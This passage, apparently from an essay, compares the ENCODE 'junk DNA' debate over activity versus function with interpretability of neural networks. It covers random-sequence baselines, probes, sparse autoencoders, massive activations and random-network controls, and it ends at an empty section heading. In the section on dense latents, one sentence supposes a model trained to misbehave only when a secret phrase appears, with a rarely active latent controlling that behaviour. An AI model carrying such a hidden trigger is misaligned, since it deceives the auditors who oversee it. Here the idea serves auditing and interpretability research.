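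Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk*, turned the paradox into a thought experiment about running ENCODE's assays on organisms whose genomes are much larger than ours. If the assays found about as many functional elements as in humans, we could reasonably regard the rest of the larger genome as junk or assign it a structural role. If the number rose with genome size, we would have to suppose that these organisms are more complex than we are, that they do the same things in a more diffuse way, or that the assays count many elements that biologists would not normally call functional. The number would probably rise, because transposable elements make up much of a large genome and tend to be active.

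One serious reply is that DNA may be useful simply as bulk. Doolittle and Brunet note a strong correlation between the amount of DNA in a cell and the volume of the cell and its nucleus, so selection may act on the amount. As with spacers, this would give a function to the DNA but not to RNA copied from it. The other serious reply, from Mattick and Dinger (2013) in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, attributes some unexpectedly large genomes to polyploidy, the possession of extra copies of the whole genome, and to repeated sequences whose significance is not yet known. Polyploidy weakens the comparison for those species, but an extra copy of a genome may be dispensable, and the repeats may be junk.

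The paradox weakens the inference from activity to function because it describes a situation in which activity could grow enormously without a matching growth in what the organism can do. We can't infer from it how much of the human genome is junk. Our genome could be unusually free of junk, although Doolittle and Brunet see little reason to think so.

An equivalent situation is easy to create in a network by adding 10,000 units to a layer that replaces negative results with zero. The new units have random incoming weights, no constant terms and outgoing weights of exactly zero. About half of them will be active on a typical input, but the network's output will not change on any possible input, because each new activation is multiplied by zero. Someone who equated activity with use would count about 5,000 additional used units per input.

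### The defence from medicine

Germain, Ratti and Boem (2014), in *Junk or functional DNA*, argue that the critics have misunderstood ENCODE's purpose, which was to help medicine. A genetic variant may change how a patient responds to a drug, or raise the risk of a disease of old age, without having affected reproduction enough for selection to act on it. Researchers who looked only for DNA that selection had preserved would miss such variants.

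Germain and colleagues describe discovery as having two steps. Researchers first record what a piece of the genome does biochemically, then look for how this activity contributes to something they want to explain. For example, the protein made from the gene *SF3B1* binds to RNA and to several other proteins. These activities suggested a role in splicing, which other evidence supports. Some mutations in the gene alter the splicing of genes involved in cancer. Germain and colleagues therefore interpret the 80% as DNA that is very likely to have a causal role in something of interest to biomedical research. They concede that, strictly speaking, not all of it can be called functional, and that most of the genome may still be junk in the evolutionary sense.

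Graur and co-authors mocked the idea that ENCODE narrows the search, since it would leave researchers with 2.7 billion bases to examine instead of 3.5 billion. Germain and colleagues reply that ENCODE also records what kind of activity each region has, which suggests specific experiments. This is a good answer, but it places ENCODE's value in the detailed annotations. A category that covers 80% of the genome would include about 80% of genetic variants chosen at random, so knowing that a variant is in it hardly helps a researcher decide which to study first.

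The weak point in their defence is the phrase "very likely". *SF3B1* is a protein-coding gene with a known role, so it is weak evidence about whether a typical transcript from outside the catalogued genes has one. Supporting the phrase would require testing randomly chosen active regions and reporting how many had an effect worth caring about. Germain and colleagues give no such rate. They also mention that even a stray binding site has some effect, because it holds a protein molecule that could have bound elsewhere, though the effect may be too small to notice. If effects like that count, causal roles are as easy to find as the critics feared.

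The two-step account describes a sensible way to use an SAE. A latent that is active on passages about fraud gives an auditor a specific hypothesis to test, such as that the model uses the latent when deciding whether to warn a customer. The auditor makes a mistake if they report the latent's activity as if it were the result of that test.

### How little of most transcripts there is

Most transcripts are rare, as we would expect if they were by-products. In a typical human cell line, fewer than 1,000 lncRNAs are present at more than one copy per cell. Hangauer and colleagues counted many more candidates at about that level, but they pooled many tissues, so their count doesn't conflict with this figure.

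In *CHESS*, Pertea, Shumate and colleagues (2018) examined abundance on a larger scale. They used software to assemble almost 900 billion reads, from 9,795 RNA samples across 31 types of human tissue, into over 30 million distinct transcripts. These came from about 700,000 places in the genome, of which only about 42,000, or 6%, looked like functional genes. The researchers attribute the rest to RNA polymerase binding to random or very weak sites.

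The 6% depends heavily on how Pertea and colleagues filtered the data. They kept the transcripts already listed in the two main reference catalogues. They generally added a new non-coding transcript only if it appeared in at least ten samples, averaged at least one in every million transcripts and contained at least one intron. These filters could exclude a functional RNA because it is rare or has no introns. They could also let through RNAs that have no function, and Pertea and colleagues say that further evidence may be needed to confirm that their newly listed genes are functional.

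The 6% also does not directly contradict ENCODE's 80%, because the 6% is a share of transcribed places and the 80% is a share of bases. GENCODE's lncRNA list has grown a great deal since 2018, and it now has roughly 17,000 more lncRNA genes than CHESS. If all of those extra genes were functional and lay in these 700,000 places, the share would rise to about 8.5%. Even on that generous assumption, more than nine in ten places where cells make RNA would have no recognised gene.

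Pertea and colleagues also compared tissues and found that 87% of their new genes were more active in at least one tissue than in the others, about the same proportion as for established genes. They say that such differences support the new genes but do not prove that these genes are real. Birney's neutral events are a good reason for this caution, since a useless transcript may appear mainly in the liver if the proteins that happen to trigger it are common there.

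### Information that the output ignores

The analogous evidence in a network usually comes from a probe. Consider a network that rates films from their reviews. Just before the output, it has a layer with two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first is 1 if the review is favourable and −1 if it is not. The second is 1 if the film is recent and −1 if it is old. The output is

$$y = h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$$

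A probe on $h_2$ identifies recent films with perfect accuracy, but setting $h_2$ to any value leaves the rating unchanged. The film's age is therefore available in the activations but incidental to the rating.

Now suppose that reviewers tend to like recent films, so that $h_1$ and $h_2$ agree on 90% of reviews and have a correlation of 0.8. The film's age then predicts the network's rating 90% of the time, although the network still does not use it. Someone relying on correlation alone would probably conclude that the network favours recent films.

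Correlation can also mislead someone who intervenes. A common way to find a direction for "recent" is to subtract the average activation for old films from the average for recent ones. In this example the result is proportional to $(0.8, 1)$, because recent films also have better reviews. A probe along this direction is still perfectly accurate, with a positive score for every recent film and a negative score for every old one. The table shows what happens to the output when an experimenter removes either direction from the activations.

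| Review and film | Share of reviews | Original output | After removing $(0,1)$ | After removing $(0.8,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, recent | 45% | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Favourable, old | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Unfavourable, recent | 5% | −1 | −1 | −1.10 |
| Unfavourable, old | 45% | −1 | −1 | −0.12 |

Both directions identify recent films perfectly. Removing the first has no effect, while removing the second shrinks the output by 88% on nine reviews out of ten. Removing the second direction does cause this drop, but it does so because part of that direction overlaps with $h_1$. An experimenter who labelled the direction "recent" would therefore explain the drop incorrectly.

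Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy demonstrated an early version of the problem in trained language models in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021). Their models had to decide how one sentence bears on another, for instance whether the first implies the second. The researchers arranged the training data so that certain grammatical properties, such as tense, could not help with this decision, but probes could still recover them from the models' activations. Much of the information came from the word representations that the models started with. In further artificial tasks, probes did considerably better than chance even on properties scattered through the data at random. These models were small by current standards, but in a model of any size, recovering a property does not show that the model uses it.

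### Features of the activations or of the model

This mistake may also occur with an SAE, even though an SAE is not trained to predict a chosen property. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that methods that decompose the activations of one layer in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, which describe how the activations are distributed, rather than features of the model, which its computations use. This is because activations inherit structure from the data, and the model need not use all of it.

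The film network shows how this can happen. An SAE that ignored $h_2$ would lose half of the variation in the layer, so its training pushes it to reconstruct the film's age as accurately as the verdict. The sparsity penalty then makes matters worse. Compare two dictionaries with four latents each, all with directions of length 1, which both reconstruct every activation exactly:

- In the first, the latents stand for "favourable", "unfavourable", "recent" and "old". Every review activates two of them with strength 1, for a penalty of 2.
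- In the second, the latents stand for the four combinations, such as "favourable review of a recent film". Every review activates one of them with strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41.

The second dictionary has the lower loss, but none of its latents corresponds to whether the review is favourable, which is the only feature that affects the network's output. Removing the latent for favourable reviews of recent films would change the rating of those films, so testing that latent alone would seem to confirm that the network has a special category for them.

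One reply is to change what the SAE is trained to preserve. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained SAEs so that the language model's final predictions stayed the same when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. These SAEs preserved more of the model's performance with fewer active latents. In the film example, this training would push the SAE towards just two latents, "favourable" and "unfavourable", with a penalty of 1. However, an SAE could preserve the output while sending information through later layers by a different route from the model's usual one. To address this, Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs to preserve the activations of later layers as well as the final predictions.

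Defenders of ordinary SAEs can also argue that a large model has limited room, so if overlapping features interfere with one another, training should tend to discard information that no later computation needs. This is plausible, and it would make a real model less wasteful than the film network. But the pressure to discard a feature depends on how much harm its interference causes, so a useless feature that rarely interferes could survive.

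Bushnaq and others have since tried to avoid the problem by decomposing the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits a network's weights into components, aiming for a set in which only a few are needed to reproduce the output on any one input. The paper tested this on very small networks. Chughtai and Bushnaq object to starting with a single layer's activations and hoping that the computation will be visible in them. This method at least starts with the weights, which carry out the computation.

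### Does stronger activity count for more?

It may be a mistake to treat all activity alike. A cell uses energy and raw materials to make each copy of an RNA, so a useless transcript at 10,000 copies per cell would be a larger burden than one at a single copy, and selection would be more likely to remove it. High abundance is therefore some evidence of function, but not proof, because a real burden can still be too small for selection to act on.

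This reasoning doesn't carry over to networks. In an ordinary layer, multiplying $n$ inputs by the weights of $m$ units takes $nm$ multiplications, whether the results are 0 or 1,000. The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. For a unit that replaces negative values with zero, and for any positive number $c$,

$$\frac{v}{c}\,\max(0,\; c\,w \cdot x) = v\,\max(0,\; w \cdot x)$$

where $w$ stands for the unit's incoming weights and $v$ for its outgoing weight. Multiplying the first by 1,000 and dividing the second by 1,000 makes the activation 1,000 times larger and changes nothing about what the network does.

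Many developers use weight decay, which acts as a kind of penalty by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. If each step removes 0.003% of a weight and nothing counteracts this, about 5% of the weight will be left after 100,000 steps. Weight decay could gradually silence a unit that contributes nothing. It is much less effective against a useless direction spread across many useful units, because those units' weights are needed for other purposes.

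*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that a few activations in these models can be as much as 100,000 times larger than the rest. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, setting a few of them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but fixing them at their average values made almost no difference. The model depends on their presence, but they carry hardly any information about the particular text, so they closely resemble indifferent DNA. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes them as acting like hidden parameters of the model, since they produce nearly constant internal states.

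Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues examined a wider range of language models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) and found that suppressing massive activations did not always cause a collapse. An activation thousands of times larger than its neighbours may therefore be essential in one model and dispensable in another, and we cannot tell which from its size.

Activity can also be strong in the sense of being frequent. Some SAE latents are active on a large share of all tokens, even though SAEs are trained to be sparse. Researchers had suspected that these dense latents were artefacts of SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, offers good evidence against this. When they removed the directions of the dense latents from a model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, far fewer dense latents appeared,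 so the cause must lie largely in the activations themselves. They also linked many dense latents to recognisable properties, including a token's position, its part of speech and the certainty of the model's next-word prediction.

The retraining experiment rules out one kind of artefact, but it cannot show that the model uses these directions, because it compares SAEs with one another and does not test the model's behaviour with and without the latents. A link to position is also weaker evidence than an effect on the output, because almost any model given word order will carry some trace of it. Low frequency is no more informative about function. If a model were trained to misbehave only when its input contains a secret phrase, the latent that detects the phrase might be inactive on millions of ordinary documents and still control the behaviour that an auditor most needs to find.

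## How much transcription random DNA produces

Biologists have tried two ways to supply the baseline that ENCODE's argument lacked. In 2015 Palazzo and Lee worked out from known biochemistry what a useless RNA should look like. Eddy had already suggested an experiment in 2013: put a very long stretch of random DNA into a cell and run the usual assays on it. Several groups have since tried versions of this, and their results range from almost no RNA to as much as an ordinary gene produces.

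### An imaginary useless RNA

Palazzo and Lee argue that biologists should assume, as a null hypothesis, that an uncharacterised non-coding RNA has no function unless they have evidence that it does. To decide what would count as evidence, they imagine an RNA that a cell makes by accident and ask which features it would have even without a function. John Mattick and others who think that much of the genome's RNA is functional have cited some of the same features in support of their view.

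One such feature is copy number. Researchers who catalogue RNAs tend to consider an RNA more credible if cells contain more of it, and Hangauer and colleagues used a threshold of roughly one copy per cell. Palazzo and Lee guess that a cell would tolerate even ten copies of a useless RNA. A typical mammalian cell holds about 10,000 copies of lncRNAs and other RNAs of unknown function, so ten more would increase the total by only 0.1%.

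Selection can't eliminate every small cost of making RNA, because in a small population chance has a large influence on which mutations spread, and slightly harmful ones can become universal. A common rule of thumb is that selection has little effect on a mutation that changes fitness by a fraction $s$ if

$$|s| < \frac{1}{2N_e}$$

where $N_e$ is the effective population size, usually far smaller than the number of individuals. Palazzo and Lee put it at 10,000 for most of human history, which gives a threshold of 0.005%.

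To convert this into an amount of RNA, they use an earlier study of long introns. Its example was a messenger RNA kept at 30 copies per cell by making about 360 new copies a day. Each copy could contain an intron of roughly 83,000 nucleotides before the added burden became significant, so the cell could make about 30 million useless nucleotides a day (360 × 83,000). That is almost 30,000 copies of a useless RNA 1,000 nucleotides long. If this RNA were as stable as the messenger RNA, the cell would contain about 2,500 copies at any time, whereas most transcripts from outside the catalogued genes average less than one. The estimate assumes that every tissue makes the RNA, and it includes only the burden of synthesis. Selection could act at much lower levels on an RNA that also did some damage.

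Tissue-specific expression seems more persuasive because it looks like regulation. Hangauer and colleagues, and Mattick and Dinger, treated it as evidence that transcripts are not just noise. Palazzo and Lee reply that useless transcripts would be tissue-specific too, because most of the proteins that switch on transcription are present only in some tissues or at some stages of development. These proteins probably bind DNA by accident quite often, since most of their binding sites differ even between closely related species and many binding events hardly affect nearby genes.

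This reply doesn't make tissue specificity worthless as evidence. Let $T$ mean that a transcript is tissue-specific, $F$ that it is functional and $J$ that it is junk. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(T \mid J)}$$

Pertea and colleagues' figure of 87%, which was about the same for their new genes and for established ones, is a rough estimate of the numerator of this ratio. If 80% of junk transcripts were also tissue-specific, the ratio would be about 1.1 and we could learn almost nothing from the pattern. If only 20% were, the ratio would be above 4. Measuring the percentage for junk would require tracking transcripts from random DNA across many tissues, which none of the experiments below did.

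Some researchers also argue that an RNA is probably functional if it gathers at particular places in the nucleus. Palazzo and Lee expect most junk RNA to be in the nucleus anyway. If it reached the rest of the cell, ribosomes could translate it into random protein fragments, which tend to clump together and stress the cell. Their laboratory also found that RNAs with essentially random sequences formed distinct spots within the nucleus, some of them in known structures called speckles.

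The last two features are splicing and polyadenylation, the addition of a tail of A bases to the end of an RNA. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which standardises the names of human genes, included both in its definition of a lncRNA. Palazzo and Lee take this to imply that RNAs with these features are more likely to be functional, which they dispute. The signals for both processes are short enough to arise by chance. In essentially random human DNA, a standard signal for the start of an intron occurs about once every 3,000 bases, and one for its end about once every 10,000. Cells also accept imperfect versions of these signals. Both processes make an RNA more stable, so cells break down much of the unprocessed junk before researchers can detect it, and the junk they do find will tend to be spliced and polyadenylated.

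Palazzo and Lee would accept very high abundance, strong conservation or a demonstrated need for the RNA as evidence against their null hypothesis. They also concede that, as far as they know, nobody had systematically studied how cells splice random RNA. The whole argument has this gap, because it shows that a useless RNA could have features such as splicing but not how often random DNA would produce such an RNA.

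### Random DNA in yeast

Gvozdenov, Barcutean and Struhl (2023), in *Functional analysis of a random-sequence chromosome reveals a high level*, ran a small version of Eddy's experiment. They generated a random sequence of 18,000 bases by computer and assembled it in yeast as part of a small extra chromosome. The yeast packaged this DNA around histones at least as densely as its own, so unusually exposed DNA does not explain the results.

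The cells transcribed the random DNA along its whole length and in both directions. The amount of RNA present, $M$, depends on how fast the cell makes it, $\beta$, and on the rate at which each molecule decays, $\alpha$:

$$M = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

Yeast made RNA from the random DNA about three times as fast as from a typical gene, but that RNA also decayed about three times as fast, so there was roughly as much of it as ordinary messenger RNA. Measuring only the amount of RNA present would give no reason to think that this DNA was meaningless.

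Measurements of the random RNA were also fairly reproducible, with a correlation of 0.94 between replicate cultures, compared with 0.99 for RNA from yeast's own genome. Birney's phrase "biologically neutral" would lead us to expect this. The positions of the polyadenylated tails followed roughly the same pattern as in yeast messenger RNA, which supports Palazzo and Lee's claim that tails need not indicate function. However, the experiments captured only RNA that had tails, so they can't show what fraction of random RNA gets a tail.

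Yeast transcribed the random DNA much more than the DNA between its own genes. Gvozdenov and colleagues infer that yeast suppresses accidental transcription in many parts of its genome. If they are right, unusually low activity can also be a sign of selection.

### A reversed gene in yeast and in mice

Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, tested a longer sequence in two very different hosts. They took 101,000 bases of human DNA containing the gene *HPRT1* and reversed their order. Reversing the bases without also swapping each one for its partner on the opposite strand (A pairs with T, and C with G) gives a sequence that neither strand contained. This destroys the gene and its control signals but preserves the proportions of the four bases, the repeats and the runs of a single base.

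Both the original and the reversed DNA were active in yeast, although neither had evolved in yeast. Each had around three times as many peaks of transcription initiation per 100,000 bases as the yeast genome. The researchers chose eight start sites, four in each version, and inserted a gene that the yeast needed to grow without the amino acid histidine. The cells grew in all eight cases. Camellato and colleagues cite similar widespread activity in yeast from a 244,000-base sequence designed to store data, and from human and bacterial chromosomes.

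In mouse embryonic stem cells, the original gene worked normally but the reversed DNA was silent. At most four sequencing reads matched it, compared with a median of 10 to 30 for equally long stretches of mouse DNA without genes. The result was the same at two places in the mouse genome.

Reversal might have silenced the DNA simply by adding CpG sites, which are places where a C comes just before a G. Mammalian DNA has few of these sites but many more places where a G comes just before a C, and reversal turns each of those into a CpG site. The number of CpG sites rose from 1,202 to 4,499, and DNA rich in them can attract proteins that silence it. The researchers therefore built another version without any CpG sites. The chemical mark associated with this kind of silencing disappeared, but the cells still did not transcribe the DNA.

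Camellato and colleagues conclude that DNA is active by default in yeast and inactive by default in mouse stem cells. They suggest that much of the faintest transcription in mammalian data is an experimental artefact, and that transcription at much higher levels may well be functional. If they are right, the high baseline in yeast is weak evidence of how much human RNA is junk.

They acknowledge that their sequence may have been too short, because even non-conserved lncRNAs occur only about once every 50,000 to 100,000 bases in the human genome. Suppose that random DNA produced transcripts just as often, scattered independently. The probability of finding none in 101,000 bases would be between

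$$e^{-2.02} \approx 0.13 \quad \text{and} \quad e^{-1.01} \approx 0.36$$

so one silent sequence is weak evidence of a difference. The version without CpG sites hardly counts as a second trial, since it is otherwise almost the same sequence. Stem cells may also be unusually quiet. Camellato and colleagues mention an experiment in which short random sequences could switch on genes in developing flies, but mostly failed to do so in early embryos.

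### A predicted baseline for the whole human genome

Eddy also thought the reversed sequence was too short, because transcription in the native human genome is patchy at this scale. *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise* (Adey, Maddock and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomising the whole genome on a computer. It then used Puffin-D, a neural network trained on measurements from human cells, to predict where transcription would start. For the native genome, Puffin-D predicted 2.26 million start sites, close to the 2.22 million in an experimental dataset.

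| Version of the genome | What it preserves | Predicted start sites | Share of native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | Everything | 2,258,412 | 100% |
| Reversed | Local proportions of the bases; repeats and runs, read backwards | 522,771 | 23% |
| Local dinucleotide shuffle | Counts of adjacent pairs, within windows of 100 bases | 444,570 | 20% |
| Global dinucleotide shuffle | Counts of adjacent pairs, across 100,000 bases | 17,272 | 0.8% |
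| Local single-base shuffle | Counts of each base, within windows of 100 bases | 8,498 | 0.4% |
| Global single-base shuffle | Counts of each base, across 100,000 bases | 101 | 0.004% |

A dinucleotide is a pair of adjacent bases. The sequences ACAGATA and AGACATA contain the same pairs, so a dinucleotide shuffle could turn one into the other. A single-base shuffle could also produce AAAACGT, which has the same number of each base but different pairs.

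Every randomised genome had far fewer predicted start sites than the native one, but the reversed genome had more than 5,000 times as many as the genome from the most thorough shuffle. This difference may be partly because the proteins that start transcription recognise short, imprecise sequences, which occur by chance much more often in some kinds of DNA than in others.

Consider a signal of eight bases, all of them A or T. If the DNA is 60% A and T throughout, with the two equally common, the probability that the signal begins at any given position is $0.3^8$, or about 6.6 in 100,000. Now suppose that half of the DNA is 80% A and T and the other half is 40%. The overall proportion is still 60%, but the probability becomes

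$$\frac{0.4^8 + 0.2^8}{2} \approx \frac{33}{100{,}000}$$

which is five times as high. A global shuffle removes this patchiness and a local shuffle preserves it.

Neither shuffle clearly gives the right baseline. If mutation alone made the genome patchy, nonfunctional DNA would be patchy too, and a global shuffle would set the baseline too low. But selection may have shaped some of the patches, such as the CpG-rich stretches around many promoters. A local shuffle would then preserve part of a functional signal and set the baseline too high.

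These predictions also depend on how well Puffin-D handles DNA unlike its training data. Adey and colleagues tested it on the reversed *HPRT1* sequences, and it correctly predicted no transcription. That is encouraging, but a model that underestimated activity in all unfamiliar DNA would pass the same test.

When Adey and colleagues shuffled only the repeats, which make up about 40% of the genome, the predicted number of start sites fell by 57%. The entire fall came from DNA they had left unchanged, while the number inside the shuffled repeats rose. They suggest that the cell's machinery does not treat neighbouring regions independently. Another possibility is that Puffin-D predicts fewer start sites whenever the surrounding DNA looks unnatural, in which case the baselines in the table are too low.

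Predictions for chromatin, the packaging of DNA with proteins, differ from those for transcription. Adey and colleagues report that Luthra and colleagues used deep learning to predict chromatin and found similar patterns in random and native DNA. Adey and colleagues think this is because any DNA in a cell must be packaged somehow, whereas a cell can leave DNA untranscribed. If both sets of predictions are right, ENCODE's chromatin measurements are much weaker evidence of function than its RNA measurements.

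### Selection, mutation bias and Moran's objection

In a conference abstract, *Most pervasive transcription in mammalian genomes is a consequence of selection*, Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2025) had attributed the large majority of mammalian transcription to selection because the reversed genome had only 20–25% as many predicted starts. They suggested that selection might favour the RNAs, favour transcription because it keeps DNA accessible, or act on transposable elements that benefit from their own transcription.

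Their 2026 paper rejects transposable elements as the main explanation because only 6–10% of start sites lie in repeats. It leaves open whether selection favours the RNAs themselves, but notes that most show little sequence conservation. Promoters of non-coding RNAs are more conserved than the transcripts, which fits better with selection for transcription itself. For example, transcription could help regulate genes by displacing proteins from the DNA.

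The paper also gives mutation bias as an explanation that doesn't require selection. Some mutations happen more often than others. If the common ones tend to create sequences where transcription can start, DNA without any function will gradually acquire start sites and may have more of them than a shuffled copy.

For example, suppose that each C or G mutates to an A or T 1.5 times as often as the reverse. Without any selection, the DNA will drift towards a balance in which the proportion of A and T is

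$$\frac{1.5}{1.5 + 1} = 60\%$$

The eight-base signal above would then be $(0.30/0.25)^8$, or about 4.3, times as common as in DNA with equal amounts of all four bases.

A bias this simple could not explain why the reversed genome has fewer start sites, because reversal preserves the proportions of the bases. The bias would have to affect their order. Human mutation does affect the order strongly, because it tends to destroy CpG sites. However, removing every CpG site from the reversed *HPRT1* locus did not produce any transcription. Adey and colleagues acknowledge this as evidence against their explanation, though it comes from one sequence in one type of cell. In support of their explanation, they note that predicted activity mostly falls as the randomisation gets harsher, as we would expect if many start sites depend on the genome's general composition.

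The biochemist Larry Moran argues in Sandwalk's *Pervasive transcription = genes + noise* (2026) that known genes explain most pervasive transcription. He estimates that an average protein-coding gene, introns included, is 61,760 bases long, so 19,500 such genes cover about 39% of the genome. Non-coding genes bring the total to about 45%, and transcribed remnants of old genes, viruses and transposable elements bring it to 50%. ENCODE found that 75% of the genome is transcribed, and Moran attributes most of the remaining third of that transcribed DNA to noise. He also objects that Adey and colleagues counted start sites without measuring how much DNA cells transcribe from them.

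This is a good objection to the paper's title. One start site might produce an RNA of 200 bases and another an RNA of two million, so an excess of start sites is a poor measure of what fraction of transcribed DNA is noise. Moran's explanation of the start sites is less convincing. He thinks most must be irrelevant to the organism because there are over two million of them but probably no more than 25,000 genes. But many of the sites are close together. Adey and colleagues' table groups them into 287,993 clusters, which is about 12 clusters per gene, compared with about 90 individual sites per gene.

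Even 12 start sites per gene is a large surplus. It may well be useless, but random sequence wouldn't necessarily have produced it. A reader commenting on Moran's post suggests that selection may have preserved a few tens of thousands of ancient start sites while copies of them spread around the genome without doing anything useful. The genome would then have many more start sites than a shuffled one, although most of them would be neutral.

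### Plant DNA in a human cell

A more direct measurement comes from a human cell line in which one chromosome contains about 35 million bases of DNA from the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. The plant DNA is almost 350 times as long as the reversed *HPRT1* locus, so Eddy's objection about length is much weaker here. Human cells also have no evolved use for plant DNA.

Early accounts of this work draw different conclusions. Sandwalk's *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025) quotes a December 2025 New Scientist article, which reported that the plant's non-coding DNA had around 80% as many start sites per 1,000 bases as human non-coding DNA. Moran concluded that almost all the activity ENCODE detected is noise. Two months later, Ganley, Adey and colleagues described transcription in the plant DNA as "sparser" than in the native genome, particularly for polyadenylated RNA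 (*The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*, 2026). They took this to suggest that many human transcripts result from selection. Their conference abstract gives no figure for the difference, and the group does not appear to have published a full paper.

The two descriptions may be compatible. A density of 80% is lower than 100%, and a small excess spread over a large genome could amount to many transcripts. Two stretches of DNA can also have similar numbers of start sites but produce different amounts of stable RNA. Random RNA decayed quickly in yeast. If human cells also break down RNA from plant DNA faster than their own, polyadenylated RNA from the plant DNA would look especially sparse.

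The 80% is harder to reconcile with the reversed genome, where Puffin-D predicted only 23% as many start sites as in the native one. Some of the gap arises because the 80% compares non-coding DNA only with other non-coding DNA, whereas the 23% counts every start site in the human genome, including those of known genes. Puffin-D may also underestimate activity in unfamiliar DNA, or plant DNA may be unusually easy for human cells to transcribe. Running Puffin-D on the plant DNA and comparing its predictions with the measurements from the cell line could help to distinguish between these possibilities.

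Plant DNA is not random either, since it has its own genes, repeats and mutation biases. This may not matter much for transcription, because Ganley and colleagues found that start sites were largely unrelated to the positions of plant genes. But most splicing occurred at the plant's own introns, so human cells evidently recognise some signals that evolved in plants. Plant DNA can therefore be a reasonable null model for where transcription starts but a poor one for splicing.

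Some splicing occurred at sites that had apparently arisen by chance, as Palazzo and Lee had predicted. These accidental introns had a length distribution much like that of human introns and completely different from that of the plant's own introns. A human-like intron length is therefore not good evidence that a transcript is functional.

### What an excess over the baseline means

If $r$ is the density of start sites in native DNA and $r_0$ is the density in the null model, the share of native start sites above the baseline is

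$$E = 1 - \frac{r_0}{r}$$

This share is 20% with the plant DNA as the baseline, 77% with the reversed genome and more than 99.99% with the harshest shuffle, although the human genome is the same in every case. The figures differ so much partly because each baseline lacks different features. The harshest shuffle destroys genes and promoters, but also patches, repeats and any ordering of the bases that mutation produces, so an excess over it could come from any of these.

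Ideally, the null model would preserve everything except the effects of selection. Researchers could approximate this by simulating the evolution of a long sequence under realistic human mutation rates, including their dependence on neighbouring bases, then synthesising parts of it and testing them in human cells. Transcription of the real genome in excess of that baseline would be difficult to attribute to mutation bias. Interpretability researchers who randomise a network must similarly decide which properties of the trained network to preserve.

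Even a perfect baseline would describe the genome as a whole and could not identify which start sites account for the transcription beyond it. If the true excess in non-coding DNA were 20%, a start site picked at random would have at most about a one-in-five chance of being part of that excess. The sites in the excess might also have been selected for the act of transcription rather than for the RNA.

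A site that arose by chance can still become useful, so it is also unsafe to infer from a chance origin that a site has no use. In the yeast experiment, the researchers inserted the gene that cells need to grow without histidine. Four of the start sites they used were in the reversed DNA, where selection had not produced them, yet the cells that relied on those sites needed the transcription that began there to grow without histidine.

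## What interpretability methods find in random networks

A neural network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a natural baseline for interpretability methods. If a method gives similar results for a random network and a trained one, those results are weak evidence that the trained network learned anything, and even weaker evidence that it uses what the method found.

### Saliency maps and control tasks

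Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of test well known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is meant to show which pixels mattered most to an image classifier's decision. The researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and found that some kinds of map hardly changed. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, so they looked convincing whether or not the classifier could recognise anything.

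A flexible probe can also learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a control task to check for this. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. In the control task, every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "cat" might always be in category 7. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can only succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points. A probe that scores 95% and 70% is less accurate on the real task but is better evidence about the model, because its selectivity is 25 points.

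A control task randomises the labels but leaves the network unchanged. It can reveal a probe that memorises, but it can't show whether the information came from training. Researchers have to randomise the network to test that.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each size. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

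| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before any training | Untrained, but fixed for each token |
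| Control | Trained | New random numbers each time a token occurs |

In the control version, the network receives a different input for the same word every time it appears. Heap and colleagues expected latents from this version to be impossible to explain.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by a method called fuzzing:

1. A language model reads passages on which the latent was active and writes a short explanation, such as "the word 'papers'".
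2. The researchers put special characters around some tokens in a set of passages. In some passages these are the tokens that activate the latent, and in others they are not.
3. The language model reads the explanation and judges which passages have the right tokens marked.

The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

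In the largest model, scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The random versions did relatively poorly in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones. On these measures, the two re-randomised versions were closer to the trained model than the step-0 version. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomising preserved the overall size of the trained weights. If so, the baseline depends on what the randomisation preserves, as it did for shuffled genomes.

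The comparison couldn't include one standard measure, which is how much worse a model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations. A random network already predicts text so badly that this measure is meaningless. Any test based on useful behaviour has the same problem, so a random network can't provide a baseline for whether a latent is used.

### Latents for single words

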